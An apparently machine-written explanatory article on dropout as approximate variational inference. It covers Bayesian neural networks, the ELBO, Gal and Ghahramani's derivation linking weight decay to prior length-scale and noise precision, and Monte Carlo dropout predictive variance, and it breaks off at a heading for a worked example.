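# Dropout as approximate variational inference: what it says about neural network uncertainty, and how far it can be trusted

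## What are dropout, Bayesian neural networks and variational inference?

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches off a random selection of units each time a training example passes through. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced it in 2012 to reduce overfitting, the tendency of large networks to fit chance patterns in their training data. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each, so its predictions come with a measure of uncertainty. Calculating exactly with this distribution is impractical for networks of useful size, and variational inference is a standard way to approximate it. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued that training with dropout already amounts to variational inference in a Bayesian model.

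### Layers, units and masks

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, adds a vector of further adjustable numbers, the biases, and usually passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. For a network with a single hidden layer between input and output, Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, write

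$$\hat{y} = \sigma(xW_1 + b)\,W_2 .$$

Here $x$ is a row of input numbers, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices, $b$ holds the biases and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. The entries of $\sigma(xW_1 + b)$ are the outputs of the hidden units, and row $k$ of $W_2$ holds the weights leading out of hidden unit $k$.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, such as the average squared error when the network predicts a quantity. Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights towards zero.

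A large network can usually fit a small training set in many different ways, most of which do worse on new data than on the training data. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) attributed this to units that become useful only in combination with particular other units. Their method, dropout, omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time a training case is presented, so that no unit can rely on another being present. They tested it on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout, together with a cap on the size of the weights entering each unit, reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random 20% of the pixels reduced it to about 110.

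Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, described the method in its now familiar form. Each unit stays on in a given pass with probability $p$, called the keep probability, so the drop rate is $1-p$. For every training case, the procedure draws a new dropout mask of independent zeros and ones, each equal to one with probability $p$, and multiplies each unit's output by its entry in the mask. Typical values of $p$ are 0.5 to 0.8 for hidden units and 0.8 for real-valued inputs. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible masks, so training with dropout resembles training $2^n$ "thinned" networks that share one set of weights, though most of them are never sampled.

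After training, every unit usually stays on. With $p = 0.5$, later layers would then receive input from twice as many units as before, so Srivastava and colleagues multiply each unit's outgoing weights by $p$. For example, a unit with output 4 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 12 in half of the training passes and nothing in the rest, an average of 6. At test time the weight becomes 1.5, so the unit contributes 6 every time. An equivalent method multiplies the surviving outputs by $1/p$ during training and leaves the weights unchanged afterwards.

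This scaling preserves the average input to the next layer, but generally not the average output of the network, because a nonlinearity comes in between. Hinton and colleagues identified a case in which the scaling is exact in a slightly different sense. With one hidden layer and a softmax output (explained below), the scaled network gives the geometric mean of the predictions of all the thinned networks. For deeper networks the scaling is an approximation, though they found that it performed about as well as averaging many random passes. The scaled network gives no spread of predictions, since the same input always produces the same output.

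Switching off a unit has exactly the same effect as setting the weights that lead out of it to zero. If $h$ is the row of hidden outputs and $z$ the mask, then

$$(h \circ z)\,W_2 = h\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(z)\,W_2\big),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ is the matrix with $z$ along its diagonal. Suppose two hidden units have outputs 2 and 5, and lead to a single output through weights 3 and 1. The network's output is $2\cdot3 + 5\cdot1 = 11$. Without the second unit it is 6, and it makes no difference whether the zero replaces the 5 or the weight of 1. So a random mask over units is also a random draw of the weight matrix, in which each row either keeps its trained values, with probability $p$, or vanishes as a block. (Papers that write the input as a column speak of columns instead of rows.) This small identity is what lets dropout into Bayesian territory, where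 the weights are random too.

### What a softmax score leaves out

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually end in a softmax function, which turns the raw outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_D$ into positive scores that add up to one:

$$\hat{p}_d = \frac{\exp(\hat{y}_d)}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\hat{y}_{d'})} .$$

The scores only compare the labels with one another under a single setting of the weights. They don't measure how firmly the training data support that setting, though they look like probabilities and people often read them as a measure of confidence. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016), the doctoral thesis that developed the dropout argument at length, gives the example of a website that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. If a visitor uploads a picture of a cat, the scores still add up to one over the dog breeds, and one breed may get nearly all of the total. *Aleatoric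 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows related mistakes by a real image classifier, EfficientNet, which wrongly labelled one test photograph "typewriter keyboard" with a score of 83% and another "stone wall" with a score of 88%.

The softmax score can be even more misleading far from the training data. With two classes, it depends only on the difference $f$ between the two raw outputs and equals $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Suppose all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the fitted difference is $f(x) = x$. At $x = 10$, the score for the favoured class is 0.99995, although no training example is nearby. Other functions might have fitted the data just as well and given a very different value there, but the score doesn't reflect this.

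The score omits epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right model and should shrink with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains however much data there is. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with a coin that someone has just handed you. Your uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic. If half the flips come up heads, the standard error on the chance of heads is about 16 percentage points after ten flips and about 1.6 after a thousand. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you couldn't predict the next flip, and that uncertainty is aleatoric.

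The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the coin example suggests. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, some based on variance and others on information or density. They trace much of the two terms' popularity in machine learning to Gal's work. The choice of quantity can determine whether epistemic uncertainty counts as high or low. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a case where only two candidates remain for an unknown probability, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the candidates, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain.

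### Bayesian neural networks

The Bayesian way to represent epistemic uncertainty is to keep every setting of the weights in play and give each its due probability. Write $\omega$ for all the weights together, $X$ for the training inputs and $Y$ for the training outputs. The prior $p(\omega)$ is a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data, commonly a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(Y \mid X, \omega)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were $\omega$. In regression it is usually a Gaussian around the network's output with variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the noise precision; in classification it comes from the softmax scores. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after taking the data into account:

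$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(Y \mid X)} .$$

To predict the output $y^*$ for a new input $x^*$, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\, d\omega .$$

This predictive integral fixes the problem in the two-class example. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally probable given the data, and at $x = 10$ one gives $f = 10$ and the other $f = -10$. Each setting alone gives a score of 0.99995, but for opposite classes. Averaging over the two settings gives each class a score of 0.5, which is sensible when the data do not show which setting is right.

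Nobody can compute the integral for a realistic network. The posterior's denominator is the evidence $p(Y \mid X)$, which is an integral of likelihood times prior over all the weights. The network's nonlinearities rule out a closed formula for it. Brute force is also infeasible, because trying only ten values for each of 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ runs through the training set, and one of the MNIST networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained had more than 65 million weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the denominator by drawing samples from the posterior, and the samples are exact in the limit of a long enough run. But Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) explain in *Variational Inference* that these methods tend to be too slow when the data set is large or the model is complex.

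Dropout's inventors saw it as a substitute for this kind of averaging that needs less computation. Srivastava and colleagues noted that dropout weights every thinned network equally, whereas a Bayesian network takes account of the prior and of how well each candidate fits the data, which they called "the more correct approach". They compared the two on a small genetics data set, where the task was to predict how cells splice RNA. An earlier Bayesian network had scored 623 bits (higher is better), their dropout network scored 567, and an ordinary network scored 440. Dropout therefore achieved most of the Bayesian network's gain over the ordinary network, though this was a test of prediction on only one data set.

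### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the impossible integral with an optimisation. One first chooses a variational family, a restricted set of distributions over the weights that are easy to handle. A popular choice is the mean-field Gaussian family, in which every weight has its own independent Gaussian. One then searches the family for the member $q(\omega)$ closest to the posterior and uses this approximate posterior in its place. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

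$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega \mid X,Y)\big) = \int q(\omega) \log \frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega \mid X, Y)}\, d\omega ,$$

which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

At first sight this gains nothing, since the formula contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. But substituting Bayes' theorem for the posterior and rearranging gives

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega \mid X,Y)\big),$$

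$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big).$$

The left-hand side of the upper equation does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the likelihood, the prior and $q$. Because the divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed the log evidence, which is why its full name is the evidence lower bound.

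The integral in the ELBO is the expected log-likelihood, which measures how well weights drawn from $q$ account for the training outputs on average. Maximizing it alone would concentrate all of $q$'s probability on the best-fitting weights. The KL divergence term penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior, and minimizing it alone would make $q$ equal to the prior. Because the log-likelihood is a sum over training examples and the penalty is not, the data influence $q$ more as the number of examples grows.

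The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Variational inference ordinarily uses $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the approximation and $p$ the posterior, because this averages over $q$, which can be sampled. The reverse order would require an average over the unknown posterior. The penalty is heavy where $q$ puts probability on weights that are very improbable under the posterior, because $\log(q/p)$ is large there. It is light where $q$ leaves out weights that are plausible under the posterior, because those regions contribute little to an average over $q$. Minimising the divergence therefore tends to produce a $q$ that concentrates where the posterior is high and misses some other plausible weights.

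A Gaussian posterior over two weights shows the size of the effect. If both weights have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the distribution is a long, thin diagonal ellipse. A mean-field Gaussian can't represent the correlation, so covering the ends of the ellipse would also put probability in the nearly empty regions on either side. The best fit is therefore too narrow. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) derives the solution for Gaussians of any dimension. In this example, it gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, less than a fifth of the true value. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead would give the correct variance of 1, but the paper also proves that an approximation with independent weights must overstate the total volume of the distribution if it gets the individual variances right.

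Blei and colleagues treat underestimated variance as a general tendency of variational inference, but note that it does not always make predictions worse. The proof for Gaussians does not automatically apply to dropout, which either keeps each row of weights or sets it to zero. The proof gives a reason to suspect that dropout's uncertainties will be too small, but this needs to be checked for dropout's own family of distributions.

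### Gaussian processes

Such checks need a model whose uncertainty can be computed exactly, usually a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a covariance function sets how strongly the values at any two inputs vary together. For regression with Gaussian noise, matrix algebra gives the exact posterior mean and variance at any new input, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of training examples. As Gal recounts, Radford Neal showed in 1995 that a Bayesian neural network with Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity.

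## Why does training with dropout amount to variational inference?

Neal's result describes networks of infinite width. Gal and Ghahramani obtained a result for finite networks trained in the usual way. They chose a variational family in which drawing a set of weights is the same as drawing a dropout mask. After one approximation and a change of scale, the ELBO for this family matches the loss that practitioners already minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. The steps are easiest to follow for a regression network with one hidden layer.

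### The prior and the likelihood

The network is again $\hat{y} = \varphi(xW_1 + b)\,W_2$, with the nonlinearity now written $\varphi$ instead of $\sigma$ because $\sigma$ will stand for a standard deviation. The network has $Q$ inputs, $K$ hidden units and $D$ outputs, so each row of $W_1$ holds the $K$ weights leading out of one input, and each row of $W_2$ holds the $D$ weights leading out of one hidden unit.

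Every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$, where $l$ is the prior length-scale. For regression, the likelihood is Gaussian with noise precision $\tau$. This is an ordinary Bayesian neural network, and dropout enters only through the approximate posterior.

In the first layer, the length-scale $l$ has the same units as the inputs. As Gal notes, a prior with variance $1/l^2$ on $W_1$ has the same effect as dividing the inputs by $l$ and using a prior with variance 1. The longer the length-scale, the more the prior favours small weights and functions that vary slowly.

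### A variational family built from masks

Take one row $w$ of either weight matrix, and let $m$ be a row of adjustable numbers of the same length. Gal and Ghahramani give the row the approximate posterior

$$q(w) = p\,\mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 I) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

This is a mixture of two narrow bumps. With probability $p$ the row lies close to $m$, and otherwise it lies close to zero. To draw from it, one first draws $z$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and then sets $w = z\,m + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. For a whole matrix, with the rows $m$ stacked into $M$ and the noise into $E$, this becomes

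$$W = \mathrm{diag}(z)\,M + \sigma E .$$

When $\sigma$ is tiny, the second term is negligible, leaving $\mathrm{diag}(z)M$, the masked weight matrix that dropout uses in a training pass. The biases have a single narrow Gaussian with no component at zero, because dropout doesn't switch biases off. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the biases become point estimates.

All the weights in a row are kept or zeroed together, so they have a strong dependence that a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent. Zeroing each weight independently would instead give DropConnect, a related method. Applied papers sometimes blur this distinction. For example, *An Approximate Bayesian Deep Learning Approach for Uncertainty-aware Differential Emission Measure Estimates* (2026), which uses MC dropout to study the Sun's corona, describes $q$ as a mixture of two delta functions (point masses) for each weight, although dropout zeroes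 weights by dropping whole units.

The optimiser can adjust only $M$ and the biases. As *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains, the user fixes $\sigma$ and $p$ in advance. Training can therefore move the bump at $m$, but it can't widen either bump, shift the other one away from zero or change how the probability divides between them.

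### One random mask per training example

The expected log-likelihood in the ELBO is a sum of integrals, one for each of the $N$ training examples:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int q(\omega) \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\, d\omega .$$

Each integral is an average over all $2^{Q+K}$ masks, which is far too many to enumerate. Gal and Ghahramani replace each one by a single random draw $\hat\omega_n$ from $q$. For the Gaussian likelihood, example $n$ then contributes

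$$\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\omega_n) = -\frac{\tau}{2}\,\big\|y_n - \hat{y}(x_n, \hat\omega_n)\big\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The estimate from one draw is noisy but unbiased, so over many draws it averages to the exact integral. The gradient is also unbiased, because the random numbers $z$ and $\epsilon$ don't depend on $M$. When $z = 0$ for some row, that row's gradient is zero on that example, as in ordinary dropout training. With suitable step sizes, gradient steps on the noisy objective converge to the same optima as steps on the exact one.

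Dropout draws separate weights for each example, whereas the Bayesian model uses a single setting of the weights for the whole data set. The expected value of the objective is the same either way, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

### The divergence from the prior

Both $q$ and the prior treat the rows as independent, so the KL term is a sum over rows. For a row of $d$ weights it splits into two parts:

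$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -H(q) - \int q(w) \log p(w)\, dw ,$$

where $H(q) = -\int q \log q$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how spread out it is.

The integral can be computed exactly. Up to a constant, the log of the Gaussian prior is $-\tfrac{l^2}{2}\|w\|^2$, and the average of $\|w\|^2$ under $q$ is $p\|m\|^2 + d\sigma^2$. The factor $p$ appears because the row is near $m$ only a fraction $p$ of the time.

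The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no closed formula, and here the derivation needs its approximation, which is Proposition 1 in Gal and Ghahramani's appendix. If the two bumps are far apart compared with their width, then anyone who sees a draw can tell which bump it came from. The entropy is then that of one Gaussian plus that of the coin flip that chose the bump:

$$H(q) \approx \frac{d}{2}\big(1 + \log 2\pi\sigma^2\big) - p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

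Neither part depends on $m$. Putting the two results together gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \approx \frac{p\,l^2}{2}\,\|m\|^2 + \frac{d}{2}\big(l^2\sigma^2 - \log(l^2\sigma^2) - 1\big) + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

With $\sigma$ and $p$ fixed, everything after the first term is a constant, and the first term is a weight-decay penalty. (The appendix prints some of the constants differently, which has no effect on the trained weights.)

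The proposition assumes a large number of hidden units because the distance between the bumps grows with the length of the row. If the entries of $m$ behave like Gaussian draws, $\|m\|^2/\sigma^2$ increases in proportion to $d$, so the bumps stop overlapping in high dimensions. This argument applies to the rows of $W_1$, which have one weight per hidden unit. A row of $W_2$ has only one weight per output, and many regression networks have a single output, so the separation there depends on a small $\sigma$. A value of $\sigma = 0.001$ is easily small enough, since even a single weight of 0.05 is then fifty standard deviations from zero.

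The original proof also assumes that the centres of all the bumps are drawn from a Gaussian, which doesn't quite fit dropout, where one centre is always zero. In *KL condition*, an appendix to the thesis, Gal assumes instead that the differences between centres are Gaussian. Trained weights needn't satisfy this either, but the approximation holds as long as the bumps are well separated. The exact entropy always lies between that of a single bump and the approximate value above, so the error is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per row, and approaches that only when $m$ is within a few $\sigma$ of zero. Proposition 1 is therefore one of the safer parts of the argument.

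### Recovering the dropout loss

Adding up the fit and the penalty gives the quantity to maximise:

$$-\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|y_n - \hat{y}_n\|^2 \;-\; \frac{l^2}{2}\Big(p_1\|M_1\|^2 + p_2\|M_2\|^2 + \|b\|^2\Big) + \text{constant},$$

where $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the keep probabilities for inputs and hidden units, and $b$ now stands for the fitted biases. Letting $\sigma$ shrink turns each $\hat{y}_n$ into the output of an ordinary dropout pass. The KL term becomes infinite as $\sigma$ reaches zero, so for now $\sigma$ has to stay very slightly positive.

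Dividing by $\tau N$ and reversing the sign doesn't move the optimum, and it gives

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|y_n - \hat{y}_n\|^2 + \frac{p_1 l^2}{2N\tau}\|M_1\|^2 + \frac{p_2 l^2}{2N\tau}\|M_2\|^2 + \frac{l^2}{2N\tau}\|b\|^2 .$$

This is the squared-error loss with dropout and weight decay. Matching it with the usual penalty $\lambda_i\|M_i\|^2$ gives the identity

$$\lambda_i = \frac{p_i\, l^2}{2N\tau}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \tau = \frac{p_i\, l^2}{2N\lambda_i}.$$

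A model with a single weight, $\hat{y} = wx$, shows why the keep probability belongs in the weight decay. Averaged over masks, the squared error for one example is $p(y - mx)^2 + (1-p)y^2$, so the data influence $m$ only through a term of size $p$. The penalty has the same factor, and it cancels when one solves for the minimum:

$$m = \frac{\sum_n x_n y_n}{\sum_n x_n^2 + l^2/\tau} .$$

This is the exact posterior mean of the weight in the model without dropout. If the weight decay lacked the factor $p$, the prior would shrink $m$ more than it should.

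### What a weight-decay setting implies

Suppose a network has 10,000 training examples, a keep probability of 0.5 and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, none of which would strike a practitioner as unusual. With a length-scale of 1, the identity gives

$$\tau = \frac{0.5 \times 1^2}{2 \times 10{,}000 \times 10^{-4}} = 0.25 .$$

The noise therefore has variance 4 and standard deviation 2. If the outputs have been rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, as is common, the implied model has noise with twice the standard deviation of the data, which nobody would choose deliberately.

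A different length-scale gives more sensible values. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, $\tau$ is 25, and the same weight decay implies $l^2 = 100$, so each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Both pairs of values give the same loss and the same trained weights, because $\lambda$ fixes only the ratio $l^2/\tau$, which is 4 here. The user has to choose either $l^2$ or $\tau$ from prior knowledge or held-out data, and the ratio then determines the other.

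The identity also depends on the number of training examples, $N$. Doubling the data while leaving $\lambda$ unchanged doubles the implied ratio $l^2/\tau$, which means a tighter prior, noisier data or both. Training on small random batches doesn't change this, because $N$ remains the size of the full training set. Some applied work sets the weight decay accordingly. For example, *Interpretable Deep Neural Network for Modeling Functional Surrogates* (2025) uses $\lambda = p/(2nH)$, where $nH$ is the number of observations, so that minimising the training loss is the same as maximising the ELBO.

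Differences in convention can easily make the implied noise wrong by a factor of two or more. Many software packages omit the $\tfrac12$ from the mean squared error, which removes the 2 from the identity and gives $\tau = 0.5$ in the example above. Gal's thesis uses $p$ for the drop rate, so its formula has $1-p$ in place of $p$. When software multiplies the surviving outputs by $1/p$ during training, the stored weights equal $p\,m$ instead of $m$, and the coefficient becomes $l^2/(2N\tau p)$, which is four times as large when $p = 0.5$.

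### More layers, other tasks and other kinds of noise

The derivation used the single hidden layer only in the formula for $\hat{y}$. A deeper network has a matrix $M_i$, a keep probability $p_i$ and a penalty $\lambda_i$ for each layer, and the rest of the derivation is the same.

In classification, the log-likelihood is the log of the softmax score for the correct label, so the usual softmax loss replaces the squared error. Classification has no noise variance to choose, and Gal and Ghahramani set $\tau = 1$. The identity becomes $\lambda_i = p_i l^2/(2N)$, so for a classifier the weight decay does determine the prior length-scale.

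Gal later generalized the argument by comparing the algorithms for variational inference and dropout training. They differ only in the gradient of the penalty and in a constant factor of $1/(N\tau)$. The two procedures are therefore equivalent whenever the gradient of the KL term equals $N\tau$ times the gradient of the weight-decay term, which Gal calls the KL condition. Engineering reviews such as *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) state the equivalence with this condition. A Gaussian prior satisfies the condition approximately, by Proposition 1. A discrete prior that restricts the weights to a finite set of values, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-l^2\|w\|^2/2}$, satisfies it exactly.

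The same argument applies to some other kinds of random noise in training. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random during training, and *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) repeats the ELBO argument with one random switch per layer, so $L$ layers give $2^L$ possible sub-networks. Multiplying units by Gaussian noise instead of a binary mask also corresponds to a variational family, but requires a different prior.

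### The Gaussian process version

Gal and Ghahramani first presented the result as an approximation to a Gaussian process, building on earlier work by Gal and Richard Turner. They start from the covariance function

$$k(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\;\varphi(w^\top x + b)\;\varphi(w^\top x' + b)\; dw\, db .$$

Two inputs have a high covariance under this function if randomly chosen hidden units tend to respond strongly to both. They then replace the integral by an average over $K$ random draws of $w$ and $b$. Each draw acts as one hidden unit, and a Gaussian process with the averaged covariance is the same as the network

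$$f(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K}}\;\varphi(xW_1 + b)\,W_2$$

with standard Gaussian weights in $W_2$. Instead of leaving $W_1$ and $b$ at their random values, they treat them as unknowns with a posterior of their own, and approximate it with the same two-bump family. Most practical networks lack the factor $\sqrt{1/K}$. One can absorb it into $W_2$ by giving those weights a prior variance of $1/K$, and the weight decay on the output layer then becomes $p_2K/(2N\tau)$, which grows with the width of the network.

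To model a network with several layers, Gal and Ghahramani use a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one Gaussian process is the input to the next. Andreas Damianou and Neil Lawrence introduced this model in 2013. Using the same covariance function at every level would put two random weight matrices between neighbouring layers, and their product has a complicated distribution. So from the second level on, Gal and Ghahramani use a covariance function with random biases but no weights of its own, and approximate its integral with a single draw.

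The alternative is to put the prior directly on the weights, as in the steps above, without using Gaussian processes. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) took this approach in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* because operations used in image recognition, such as convolution and pooling, don't necessarily have a Gaussian process counterpart. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a kernel, to every patch of an image. Laying out the patches as rows makes this a matrix product, so the derivation for ordinary layers applies. However, the random switches differ from patch to patch, so a kernel can be zero in one part of the image and active in another during the same pass.

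Both versions lead to the same training loss. The Gaussian process version helps explain how the uncertainty behaves, since the nonlinearity and the prior together act as a covariance function. But it requires two approximations. It first replaces the deep Gaussian process with a finite network, using one draw per integral in the upper levels, and then replaces the posterior with $q$. The Bayesian neural network version needs only the second approximation, so it is the better one to rely on.

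### Conditions, and what happens without them

The full result applies to a network with dropout before every weight layer, including dropout on the inputs. A layer without dropout in effect has a keep probability of 1, so its approximate posterior is a point mass and training gives a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable setting of the weights. Networks that use dropout in only some layers mix MAP estimates with Bayesian ones. Image classifiers have often used dropout only in the last few layers. Gal describes such a network as a fixed transformation of the image followed by a Bayesian neural network. Repeated random passes then reflect uncertainty about how to combine the features the early layers extract, but not about the features themselves.

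With some nonlinearities, we can choose which weights to treat as random. ReLU maps zero to zero, so dropping a hidden unit has the same effect as setting its incoming weights and bias to zero. Gal and Ghahramani note that dropout can therefore also be read as placing a distribution over the biases. The network's predictions are the same either way.

Dropout must also be on during training, with the same keep probability as at prediction time. Training without dropout optimises the weights for the full network. If random masks are added afterwards, the random passes come from a distribution that was never fitted to the posterior by maximising the ELBO. The same problem arises when training with $p = 0.9$ and predicting with $p = 0.5$. However, a network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

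Weight decay is easy to overlook, but setting it to zero makes $l^2/\tau$ zero, which requires either an infinitely wide prior or noiseless data. People also often leave only the biases out of the penalty, which amounts to giving them a flat prior. Using a single $\lambda$ for all layers is less of a problem. If the layers have different keep probabilities, a single $\lambda$ just implies different length-scales, with $l_i^2 = 2N\tau\lambda/p_i$.

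The derivation takes the keep probability $p$ as given. The user picks it, usually by comparing several values on held-out data, and Gal advises tuning it this way to get well-calibrated uncertainty. Later methods learn $p$ during training, which requires keeping the terms in $p$ that the usual loss omits as constants.

### "Equivalent to an approximation"

Gal and Ghahramani describe a dropout network as "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" to the deep Gaussian process. The equivalence is between two optimisation problems. The weights that minimise the dropout loss are also, up to the error in Proposition 1, the values of $M$ that bring $q$ as close to the posterior as its family allows. But the derivation does not bound the divergence that remains, so $q$ may still be a poor approximation.

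In the one-weight model, the exact posterior is a Gaussian centred on $m$. The approximation puts a fraction $p$ of its probability at $m$ and the rest at zero, so its mean is $pm$. With a keep probability of 0.5, the average prediction of MC dropout is therefore half what it should be, even though training has found the optimal $m$ and every step of the derivation holds. Networks with many units can compensate in practice, because the remaining units are trained to make up for the missing ones, but the equivalence doesn't guarantee this.

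Ordinary training without dropout also counts as variational inference. Setting $p = 1$ in the derivation removes the bump at zero and leaves the standard loss with weight decay, which amounts to MAP estimation. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) list MAP estimation as variational inference with a single point mass. A network trained this way expresses no uncertainty about its weights. Knowing that a method is a form of variational inference therefore tells us little about the quality of its uncertainty estimates, which depends almost entirely on the variational family.

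For that reason, Gal's thesis goes too far when it concludes that a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian neural network and has all the properties of one. Such a network has an approximate posterior from one particular family, and analysis and experiments are needed to determine which properties of the exact posterior that family shares.

### Earlier and rival Bayesian readings

Others had already connected dropout with Bayesian inference. In *Fast dropout training*, Wang and Manning (2013) aimed to speed up dropout. The total input to a unit is approximately Gaussian because it is a sum of many independently masked terms. Instead of drawing masks, they sampled from this Gaussian or integrated over it. They also showed that the Gaussian version maximises a lower bound on the evidence.

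Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian encourages dropout*, came closer to the later argument. Maeda treats the mask $z$ as the unknown quantity with a prior $p(z)$, and the weights $\theta$ as settings to optimise. For any distribution $q(z)$ over masks,

$$\log p(Y \mid X, \theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{n}\sum_{z} q(z)\log p(y_n \mid x_n, z, \theta) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

If $q(z)$ equals the prior, the KL term vanishes, and maximising the remaining term over $\theta$ is dropout training. The uncertainty here is about which units belong in the network. There is no prior on the weights, so this reading does not explain weight decay, whereas Gal and Ghahramani could connect weight decay with the length-scale and the noise. They also made the masks part of the approximation instead of the model, so they could say that dropout approximates the posterior of a standard Bayesian neural network.

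There are other interpretations of dropout. Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt (2015), in *Bayesian Dropout*, use an entropy-based method to derive it as optimal inference under constraints. Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that MC dropout is better understood as changing the model by adding a prior that favours switched-off weights. On their reading, the method makes a point estimate of the weights and then samples the masks from their prior, without updating that prior on the data. The algorithm is the same under all of these interpretations, so its fit with Gal and Ghahramani's derivation can't show that theirs is the right one. Gal and Ghahramani and their critics agree that in standard dropout the training data determine the weights and the user chooses how often each unit is switched off.

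## How do repeated random passes give a prediction and an uncertainty?

Once training has fixed the weights, MC dropout makes its predictions with the masks still on. Every random pass uses one draw of the weights from the approximate posterior $q$, so averaging many passes approximates the predictive integral, with $q$ in place of the true posterior. For a regression network and a new input $x^*$, the steps are:

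1. Draw fresh masks for all layers, with the same keep probabilities as in training.
2. Run $x^*$ through the masked network and record the output $\hat{y}_t$.
3. Repeat until there are $T$ outputs.
4. Take their mean as the prediction, and compute the variance from their spread.

In symbols, Gal and Ghahramani estimate

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t , \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y^*) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \bar{y}^{\,2}\right).$$

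The bracketed term is the sample variance of the passes. The formula adds $1/\tau$ because observations vary even when the weights are fixed. For one setting of the weights, an observation $y^*$ has mean $\hat{y}$ and variance $1/\tau$, so the average of $y^{*2}$ is $1/\tau + \hat{y}^2$. Averaging this over the random weights and subtracting the squared mean gives the formula.

The term $1/\tau$ represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the passes represents epistemic uncertainty. The value of $\tau$ comes from the weight-decay identity or from tuning on held-out data. Seoh (2019) points out in *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout* that using a single $\tau$ treats the noise as equally large at every input. Seoh trained a small network on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and tried several values of $\tau$. The overall pattern of the uncertainty stayed the same, and only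 the width of the constant band around it changed.

### Three hidden units, worked by hand

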